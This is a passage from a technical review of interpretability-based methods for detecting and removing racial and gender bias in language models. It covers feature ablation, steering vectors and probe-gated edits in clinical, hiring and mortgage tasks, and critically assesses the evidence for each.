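| Pain medication | 9B | −0.20 | 0.3% |

All five gaps were statistically significant. In the pain cases, the smaller model favoured Black patients and the larger one favoured white patients.

To choose which features to edit, the researchers looked for every feature whose description concerned race or ethnicity and removed false matches by hand. This left seven features in the 2B model and nine in the 9B model. They set these features to zero, as in SHIFT.

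The edit may have reduced bias even though the percentages in the last column are small, because the logit difference reflects everything in the note and race may account for very little of it. Suppose the logit difference is 5.15 for a Black patient and 5.00 for a white patient. An edit that lowers the Black patient's figure to 5.00 removes the whole race gap but changes that figure by only 2.9%. An edit that subtracts 2 from both figures lowers them by about 40% but leaves the gap unchanged.

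The race gap, which is the relevant measure, also changed little. Ablation had no effect on it in three tasks. It reduced the gap by 0.05 for uterine fibroids (about a tenth of the original gap) and by 0.03 for gestational hypertension (about a sixth). Adding the sentence "Do not make assumptions about the patient based on their race" significantly reduced the gap in four of the five tasks. For cocaine abuse it over-corrected, and the model became more inclined to answer yes for white patients.

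### Where the race signal went

Editing a model's race features is a different problem when the model invents a patient than when it judges one. To invent a patient, the model has to write a word such as "Black", and a feature that responds to "African American" is closely tied to that word. When the model judges a patient, the race is already in the text, and the concern is how it affects an answer about something else.

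Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, provide some evidence for this distinction. They searched three open models for race-related neurons, using sentences from clinical notes that either stated the patient's race or only implied it through a language or country. They found partly different neurons for the two kinds of sentence. For Black patients, they found neurons for words such as "African" and "black" when race was stated, and also neurons for places such as the Caribbean when it was implied.

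The researchers then had the models guess patients' race from the implied clues alone. Llama-3.1-8B labelled 395 of 537 white patients as Asian. To correct each model's most common mistake, Hu and colleagues forced the relevant neurons to strongly negative values. Editing the neurons for stated race eliminated the original wrong label in all three models, and 75–100% of the answers became correct at the mildest setting. Some of the original mistakes remained when they edited the neurons for implied race instead. The edit therefore worked best on neurons tied to racial terms, in a task where the answer was a racial term. The study did not test diagnoses or treatments, and two of the models had made their most common mistake only 27 and 16 times.

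Race may also be spread over more of the model than gender is. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study from the group that ran the SAE experiments, tested this by patching, which copies activations from one prompt into another. The researchers took the feed-forward activations for "Male" in "The patient is Male" and inserted them while the model was generating a fictional patient with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. In Gemma-2-9B, patching one layer raised the share of male patients from 7% to 92%. When they patched one layer for race, only 23% of the generated patients had the intended race, but patching several neighbouring layers at once raised this to 91%.

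However, the spread of race information across layers can't fully explain why the ablation failed. Ahsan and Wallace repeated the ablation in five layers at once, from the middle layer onwards, and it worked no better.

The two versions of each hospital note differ only in the patient's stated race, and later layers work only from the residual stream, so the whole race gap has to pass through the edited middle layer in some form. If ablating the race features there leaves the gap in place, the signal must be in other SAE features or in the error term. The choice of layer could still matter, because race might be concentrated in fewer features in earlier layers. In OLMo-7B, another open model, Ahsan and colleagues found that patching affected race at layer 4 as well as in the middle layers.

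Other features quite likely also carry a race signal, because Ahsan and Wallace selected features by their descriptions, whereas SHIFT starts with those that most affect the answer. If the term "African-American" slightly activates a feature for high blood pressure, and that feature raises the predicted risk, race affects the answer through a feature that nobody would label as racial.

Ahsan and Wallace suspect that racial and clinical information are entangled in the model's features, which would be hard to fix. Ablating the feature for high blood pressure would also remove information a doctor needs, but keeping it would mean deciding, case by case, whether it reflects the patient's blood pressure or race. Even the features they selected weren't purely racial. Several in the 9B model responded to countries or languages, which may matter clinically if a patient has recently travelled or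 needs an interpreter.

The SAE may also have missed part of the signal. An autoencoder also failed to isolate race in the mortgage decisions studied in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026). Researchers could test for missed signal by running both versions of a note and exchanging only their error terms. If the race gap shrank, the error term would contain some of the signal. Ranking features by how much their strength differs between the two versions would show whether the signal is in features with clinical labels.

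In Northeastern University's *New research decodes hidden bias in health care LLMs*, Ahsan suggests that doctors could use SAE features to see when race is informing an answer. This use doesn't require ablation to work, but the features may be an unreliable warning. Ablating any single race feature changed the logit difference by at most about 0.07, so a feature can be active and have almost no influence. Race could also affect an answer while these features are inactive, since most of the race gap didn't depend on them.

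### When equal predictions are the wrong aim

Ahsan and Wallace treated race as irrelevant to all five tasks. That is clearly right for pain medication, because every patient in those cases needs it, but less clearly right for disease risk. According to Northeastern University's article, gestational hypertension is more common in people of African descent, and cystic fibrosis in people of Northern European descent.

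Suppose that among patients with identical notes, 12% of group A and 6% of group B have a condition, and the groups are the same size. A model that ignores group membership would estimate everyone's risk at 9%. The name-swap gap would be zero, but a hospital that tests patients whose risk is above 10% would test nobody, including the patients in group A, whose 12% risk should qualify them.

A difference between populations doesn't prove that race should affect the prediction for a particular patient. The note may already contain the reasons for the difference, such as blood pressure readings or a family history, in which case race adds nothing. Whether race is informative is a medical question that has to be settled separately for each condition. Ablation reduced the gap in only two tasks, gestational hypertension and uterine fibroids. Removing race is hardest to justify in these tasks, because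 their most influential race features were the ones that linked Black patients with the condition.

Equal shares can be the wrong target for invented patients too. Ahsan and colleagues cite earlier research in which 97% of the rheumatoid arthritis patients GPT-4 invented were women. The true figure is about 66%, so an edit that produced 50% would still be inaccurate.

### Editing only when a probe detects bias

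The edits so far apply to every input, including those the model would have handled fairly. Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *FairSteer*, add a check before the edit:

1. Train a probe on the activation at the end of the prompt to distinguish stereotyped answers from neutral ones.
2. Take 110 pairs of prompts that contain the same question but end with either a biased or an unbiased answer. Average the difference between their activations to get a steering vector.
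3. For each new question, let the probe give a score between 0 (biased) and 1 (unbiased). Add the vector if the score is below 0.5, and otherwise change nothing.

One question is which of two people, aged 58 and 28, forgot about their meeting. The text doesn't include this information, so the unbiased answer is that there is not enough information, and the stereotyped answer is the older person.

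Unlike ordinary steering, FairSteer can also change the distance between groups, because it shifts only the activations the probe flags. The check made a large difference to accuracy on BBQ, a set of 58,492 such questions:

| Model | No edit | Vector always added | Vector added only when the probe detects bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 48.6% | 52.8% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.0% | 62.2% | 90.2% |
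| Mistral 7B | 62.2% | 59.8% | 73.4% |

In some BBQ questions the text does give the answer. Always pushing the model towards "not enough information" probably makes it miss these.

The BBQ results overstate how well the method would work on new material, because the data for training and validating the probe included all the BBQ questions. On UNQOVER, another set of questions about stereotypes, Llama 3 8B still improved from 20.8% to 58.0%. General ability hardly changed. Scores on MMLU fell by at most 0.4 points, although the probe's data also included MMLU questions, which would have helped it detect when to do nothing. Scores also barely changed on two sets of science questions that were not in its data.

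Bias is harder to detect in clinical decisions than in answers to BBQ questions, where a stereotyped answer is recognisable on its own. To tell whether race or gender affected an answer such as "Yes, this patient is at risk", we have to compare it with the model's answer to the same note under another race or gender. The probe would therefore need to be trained on pairs of notes that differ only in that attribute.

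### Correcting answers without naming the feature

Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, try to avoid the need for such pairs. Their method tracks how the model's margin between "Yes" and "No" changes from layer to layer, without looking for gender or any other spurious feature. The margin is the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No". The method computes it at each layer with the logit lens, which applies the model's final word-scoring step to the activations of earlier layers.

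The method compares the margin at an early layer, chosen for each note just before the model appears to commit to an answer, with the margin at the last layer:

- If both favour the same answer and the preference has grown by more than a threshold, it reinforces that answer.
- If both favour "Yes" but the preference has not grown enough, it pushes towards "No".
- In all other cases, it leaves the answer alone.

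At the strength the researchers used for their main results, the method either adds the early layer's margin to the last layer's margin or subtracts it. If the margin is 2 at the early layer and 1.8 at the last, the preference for "Yes" has not grown, so the method subtracts 2, which leaves −0.2 and changes the answer to "No". If the margin grows from 2 to 4, the method adds 2, which raises it to 6.

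Reinforcing an answer could correct a mistake when the margins favour the right answer but the model generates a different one, which Sakib and colleagues found in most mistakes of this kind. The prompt's third option, "Questionable", might explain some of these cases, since a model can prefer "Yes" to "No" and still answer "Questionable".

In the main test, Llama 3.1 8B classified hospital discharge notes by whether the patient had each of 16 diseases. It did this twice for every note, once with the line "The patient is a male" in the prompt and once with "female". The answers differed for 25.1% of the notes, ranging from 9.7% for gout to 53.5% for hypertension. The notes stayed the same, so one of the two prompts would often have contradicted the pronouns in the note. Some of the changes may be due to this contradiction rather than to the model's associations with men and women.

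| Method | Mistakes corrected | Correct answers spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory-guided steering | 17.7% | 1.3% | +201 |
| Prompt: use only documented clinical findings | 12.9% | 2.8% | −126 |
| Prompt: be objective | 20.5% | 3.6% | −83 |
| Prompt: reason step by step | 35.7% | 47.5% | −6,206 |
| Trajectory-guided steering* | 17.7% | 1.2% | +146 |
| Contrastive steering* | 2.0% | 0.3% | +3 |
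| FairSteer* | 11.0% | 1.5% | +19 |

An asterisk marks results measured on about 70% of the notes, because contrastive steering and FairSteer needed the rest for training. Contrastive steering adds the average difference between paired prompts to every input, without FairSteer's check.

The prompt asking for objectivity corrected more mistakes than trajectory-guided steering, but it spoiled more answers than it corrected. The figures imply that the model was right nearly seven times as often as it was wrong, so spoiling even a small share of its correct answers outweighs many corrections. By the same calculation, trajectory-guided steering corrected about 400 answers and spoiled about 200.

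The table counts mistakes rather than differences between men and women, and none of the three prompts included an instruction to ignore gender, so it doesn't show that instructions are worse at reducing bias. The instruction that worked for Ahsan and Wallace explicitly mentioned race.

Trajectory-guided steering made the answers depend less on gender. The share of notes with different answers for men and women fell from 25.1% to 21.5% overall, and from 53.5% to 38.0% for hypertension, but it rose by more than three percentage points for two of the 16 diseases. The method corrected 19.8% of the mistakes that occurred under only one stated gender and 4.9% of those that occurred under both. A uniform push towards the right answer corrected the two kinds at similar rates, 13.7% and 14.8%, so the first kind was not simply easier to correct.

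The method also produced net gains with Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B. On a separate task, identifying drug use from patients' social histories, the spurious feature was any mention of alcohol or smoking. Removing these mentions changed 31.7% of the answers without the method and 16.8% with it. But at half the chosen strength or less, the method introduced more errors on this task than it fixed. The method doesn't require altered notes, but a hospital would still need some notes with known diagnoses to set the strength.

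Sakib and colleagues did not test race. Their method changes only the final scores for the possible answers, so any information about a patient's gender stays in the model's activations. The model still gave different answers for men and women on more than a fifth of the notes.

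## Mortgage decisions that look fair while race stays active inside the model

Researchers have made most edits so far to reduce a bias they could see in the model's answers. In a test of mortgage underwriting, Google's Gemma-3-12B showed no racial bias in its answers, but its activations still differed between applicants with Black and white names. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann of the Bank of England argue that this difference is a hidden bias that could affect decisions.

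### Equal approval rates

Tripathy and Buckmann wrote 1,500 pairs of invented applications. Both applications in a pair had the same credit score, income, county, loan amount and ratio of loan to property value, but one had a name common among Black Americans and the other a name common among white Americans. Each group's names came from a list of 15. The model could answer only A (approve) or B (deny), because the software blocked every other token.

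Gemma approved 27.27% of the applications with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names. Its answers differed in only 22 pairs, 12 in favour of the white name and 10 in favour of the Black name. With so few disagreements, the test would have detected a gap of more than about one percentage point. Opposite biases partly cancelled out in Gao and colleagues' hiring test of Llama-3.1-8B, but they could have changed few of the decisions here.

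Race had no significant effect on the logit difference between approval and denial either. This difference can reveal a bias too small to change the decision.

### A difference that grows through the layers

The researchers then took the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer. At each layer, they subtracted the average activation for white names from the average for Black names to get a difference vector, *μ*.

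The length of *μ* starts near zero, because every prompt ends with the same token and attention has not yet brought in information about the name. It grows to about 1,200 at the next-to-last layer, then falls to about 8 at the last layer. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model amplifies a racial signal and then suppresses it as a final safeguard.

Both conclusions are doubtful. *μ* was about 1% of the size of the activations at both layer 24 and layer 46, so it grew roughly in proportion to them. The fall at the end may also be due to scale. Gemma rescales its activations just before choosing a word, and common software for running such models reports the last layer's activations after this step. If the figure of 8 comes from rescaled activations, it doesn't show that the model removed the difference. Removing the difference should also have made the activations within a pair point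 in more similar directions, but they pointed in almost the same direction through most of the model and slightly less so at the last layer.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) didn't help to identify the signal. The researchers searched four layers for SAE features whose strength differed by race among applicants with similar finances, but the features they found had no recognisable connection to race. They suggest that the signal may be spread over many features, or that SAEs with about 16,000 features were too small. The signal could also be too weak for an SAE to capture. SAE training penalises squared error, and a difference 1% as long as an activation accounts for only 0.01% of the activation's squared length, so an SAE can omit it with almost no increase in error.

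### Turning approvals into denials

To test whether the difference could affect decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann steered the model by adding multiples of *μ* to its activations. A positive multiplier pushes an application towards the average for Black names, and a negative one towards the average for white names. They tried multipliers of up to 40 at every second layer, using 100 pairs of applications.

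Gemma had approved 32 of the applications with white names. Pushing its activations for these applications towards the average for Black names in layers 18 to 24, with a multiplier of 40, turned nearly all the approvals into denials. Pushes in early or late layers had little effect.

To test whether the large differences in late layers were just noise, the researchers added *μ* from layers 40 to 46 at layer 24, where the model was sensitive. With the vector from layer 46, a multiplier of 10 was enough to turn all 32 approvals into denials. They conclude that the late layers still carry information relevant to the decision but no longer respond to it.

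The vector from layer 46 is also much longer than layer 24's own vector, so the same multiplier gives a stronger push. Multiplying a vector of length 1,200 by 10 gives a push of 12,000. If layer 24's vector had a length of 100, even a multiplier of 40 would give a push of only 4,000. Comparing vectors of equal length would show whether those from later layers carry a stronger signal.

A placebo test has a similar weakness. Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the experiment with pairs of two white names or two Black names. The resulting vectors were much shorter and turned far fewer approvals into denials, which they take as evidence that the effect depends on race and not just on changing the name. But a shorter vector also changes the model's activations less, which could itself explain why fewer decisions changed. If both names in each pair came from the same list, their effects would largely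 cancel out in the average, however strong they were. A better placebo would compare two fixed groups of white names and scale the resulting vector to the length of the racial vector.

### Why one direction had more effect

The study tested four combinations of name, decision and push. The third column shows what would happen if pushes in opposite directions had equal and opposite effects.

| Application | Push | Expected change | Result |
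|---|---|---|---|
| White name, approved | Towards Black average | Denial | Nearly all changed |
| Black name, denied | Towards white average | Approval | Few changed |
| Black name, approved | Towards white average | None | Few changed |
| White name, denied | Towards Black average | None | Few changed |

The result for the third row is less certain, because the study's text calls these applications denials although its design lists them as approvals.

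Only the second row differs from the expected pattern. Tripathy and Buckmann interpret this asymmetry as a directional bias that tests of the model's decisions can't detect. But the first two rows differ in the original decision as well as in the name. Gemma denied about 70% of the applications, and many of the denied ones may have been so far below the threshold that a push strong enough to reverse a weak approval might not reverse them. A strong push might also disrupt how the model processes the finances and make it deny applications by default. Comparing approvals and denials equally far from the threshold would test the first explanation, and pushing in a random direction would test the second.

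The asymmetry also varied between models. Qwen2.5-14B made equally fair decisions, but steering worked best on applications with Black names and in later layers. Llama-3.1-8B, when steered, mostly stopped favouring either permitted answer. At its sensitive layers, the combined probability of A and B was below 50%, which suggests that steering had disrupted the model's ability to answer at all. An auditor therefore can't assume that a hidden racial signal puts the same group at risk in every model.

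### Whether the model normally uses the signal

Steering shows that the signal can change decisions, but not that it normally does. Changing the name moves the activation by *μ* on average, which is the signal's natural strength, and this changed the decision in only 22 of 1,500 pairs. Steering with a multiplier of 40 moves the activation by 40*μ*, which at layer 24 is about 40% of the activation's usual size.

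Large pushes can trigger computations that never occur with ordinary inputs. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, construct a small network in which this happens even with a multiplier of 1. Its activations have four numbers, and one of its units calculates:

unit = *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *x*₃ − *x*₄, or zero if the result is negative

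Class A activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B activations are (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). The unit outputs zero for all four. The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which the unit outputs 0.5. That output alone makes the network classify the input as A, although the unit contributes nothing when the network recognises real members of class A.

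Researchers can reduce this risk by keeping the push within the model's usual range. Cyberey and colleagues scaled their vectors so that multipliers from −1 to 1 covered the range of gender or race signals in a separate set of texts. Their method didn't find bias everywhere, since steering mostly had little effect in university admissions and medical questions. Strongly gendered names roughly reproduced their credit-scoring result, which is better evidence of a hidden bias than a decision that changes only after a push of forty times the natural difference.

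Tripathy and Buckmann describe the racial signal as suppressed, which implies that it once affected decisions. They could not check whether it had, because the version of Gemma without instruction tuning approved every application. They did find that prompts and light further training could make the instruction-tuned model's decisions racially biased.

### What a midpoint edit might do

The study tested adding the racial signal but not removing it. Affine concept editing, which sets every application's racial signal to the midpoint between the groups, would move a typical application by only half of *μ*. The smallest shift in the steering tests was ten times as large, so the asymmetry at high multipliers doesn't predict what this edit would do.

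If decisions respond only to very large pushes, the midpoint edit would change almost nothing. But if the asymmetry also exists at natural strength, the edit could create a gap. Suppose moving applications with white names to the midpoint lowers their scores by 1, while moving those with Black names leaves their scores unchanged. Because the groups started with equal scores, white applicants would then be 1 point behind. This could happen if the direction normally favours white names by 1 point and another signal, which the edit doesn't remove, favours Black names by the same amount. In this example, a different reference value would change how many applications the model approves but would not close the gap.

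Something similar may have happened in Nguyen and Tan's hiring test, where averaging LLaMA's race subspace made its decisions more biased. For Gemma, researchers could apply the midpoint edit to all 3,000 mortgage applications and count the decisions that change, then do the same with random directions. Comparing the counts would show whether the race signal affects decisions at its ordinary strength.

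### Expertise scores that vary when answers do not

Fuentes and Mueller also found differences between groups in a model's activations that mostly didn't appear in its behaviour. They used a direction that represents competence rather than race, running from novices' sentences to experts'. An activation's component along this direction is its expertise score.

They asked three models 100 questions about each of 20 occupations, adding a phrase such as "For reference, I'm a woman". Gemma-2-2B's expertise scores were higher for white and Black users than for Hispanic and Asian users, while Gemma-2-9B's were high for Black, Hispanic and low-income users. The reading level of the answers changed with income but hardly changed with race or gender. However, answers at the same reading level could still differ in content or tone.

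In the hiring test, Fuentes and Mueller steered the models at the last token before the answer. They added five times the difference between experts and novices, or subtracted five times that difference (ten times for Gemma-2-9B).

| Model | Hired when steered towards novice | Hired without steering | Hired when steered towards expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
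| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

The paper's detailed results show no significant demographic differences in expertise scores or hiring rates for this task, although its main text describes such differences in the internal signals. In Gemma-2-9B, the average scores for Black and white men and women were all between 67.0 and 67.3. The internal differences therefore appeared when users asked questions about an occupation, not when they applied for a job.

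Removing the expertise direction would be a poor remedy even if race did affect it, because competence is a legitimate reason to hire someone. The edit should remove only the influence of race on the score.

### Removing the signal as a precaution

The best argument for removing a dormant signal is that a model that looks fair in one test may not be fair under other conditions. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring test, the same Gemma model looked fair until the prompt included details about the company. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) compared ways of testing models on hiring, lending and emergency medicine, and found that the design of the test could matter about as much as demographic bias. *Silenced Biases* (Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues, 2026) also found that models' direct answers could hide unfair preferences, which appeared when steering made the models refuse less often.

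Ablation has prevented a hidden bias from returning in at least one case. In *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B continue sentences such as "My friend is a nurse". They scored how much the gender of the people it described varied by profession, from 0 (no variation) to 1 (maximum). Further training reduced the bias, but a prompt asking for stereotypes brought the score back to 0.39. Ablating the gender direction in every layer lowered it to 0.11. A hidden association can also reappear in an ordinary task without such a prompt. The trained model was still about as biased as it had been before that training when it wrote bedtime stories.

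A precautionary edit would have much less to correct in the mortgage model. It could remove the disagreement in at most 22 of 1,500 pairs, and it might change many other decisions, as Karvonen and Marks's edit did when it made this model more lenient towards job candidates. An edit also gives little protection against someone who can retrain the model, because that person could switch the edit off.

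A model may need to recognise race to avoid bias. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, asked Llama 3 70B to match the words "black" and "white" with pairs such as "revolver" and "wallet". The model matched "black" with the negative word in 64.1% of cases before post-training and 91.4% afterwards. The post-trained models tended to represent "black" and "white" as colours rather than races. Inserting activations from a prompt about race into the smaller Llama 3 8B reduced its rate from 97.3% to 71.2%.

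This is weak evidence about mortgages, because linking "black" with "revolver" may partly reflect the colour of the object. When the prompts used names instead, the 70B model paired the negative word with the Black name in only 38.5% of cases. Still, the experiment shows that strengthening a racial signal can reduce bias.

Removing all group information can also make error rates less equal when outcomes differ between groups. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Taiwanese credit records, after removing half the positive cases from one group to make the outcomes more unequal. Making the representations the same for both groups increased the gap in error rates from 8 to 14 percentage points. Making them the same only among people with the same outcome reduced the gap to 1 point without reducing predictive performance.

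These were small models trained on tables, and the method changed much more than a single direction. Tripathy and Buckmann's invented applicants had identical finances in both groups, so their data can't show whether an edit would also remove information about risk. An edit could do so with real applicants, whose finances may differ by race. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) describes a related danger, in which a model trained not to judge a group may discard useful information its members provide. Parikh and colleagues, however, found that ordinary training encoded more demographic information than the predictions needed, and they favour reducing the excess.

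If a model treats matched applicants equally, the evidence supports testing it on the lender's actual prompts before editing it. If it treats matched applicants differently on those prompts, researchers can measure whether the edit removes the difference and how many other decisions change.

Tripathy and Buckmann don't settle whether developers should remove racial information. They propose that regulators ask developers to show that adding demographic vectors at sensitive layers doesn't systematically change decisions. If the vectors are multiplied by as much as 40, a model could fail this test even if it treats applicants fairly. Keeping the added vectors within the range that real applications produce would make a failure much more informative.
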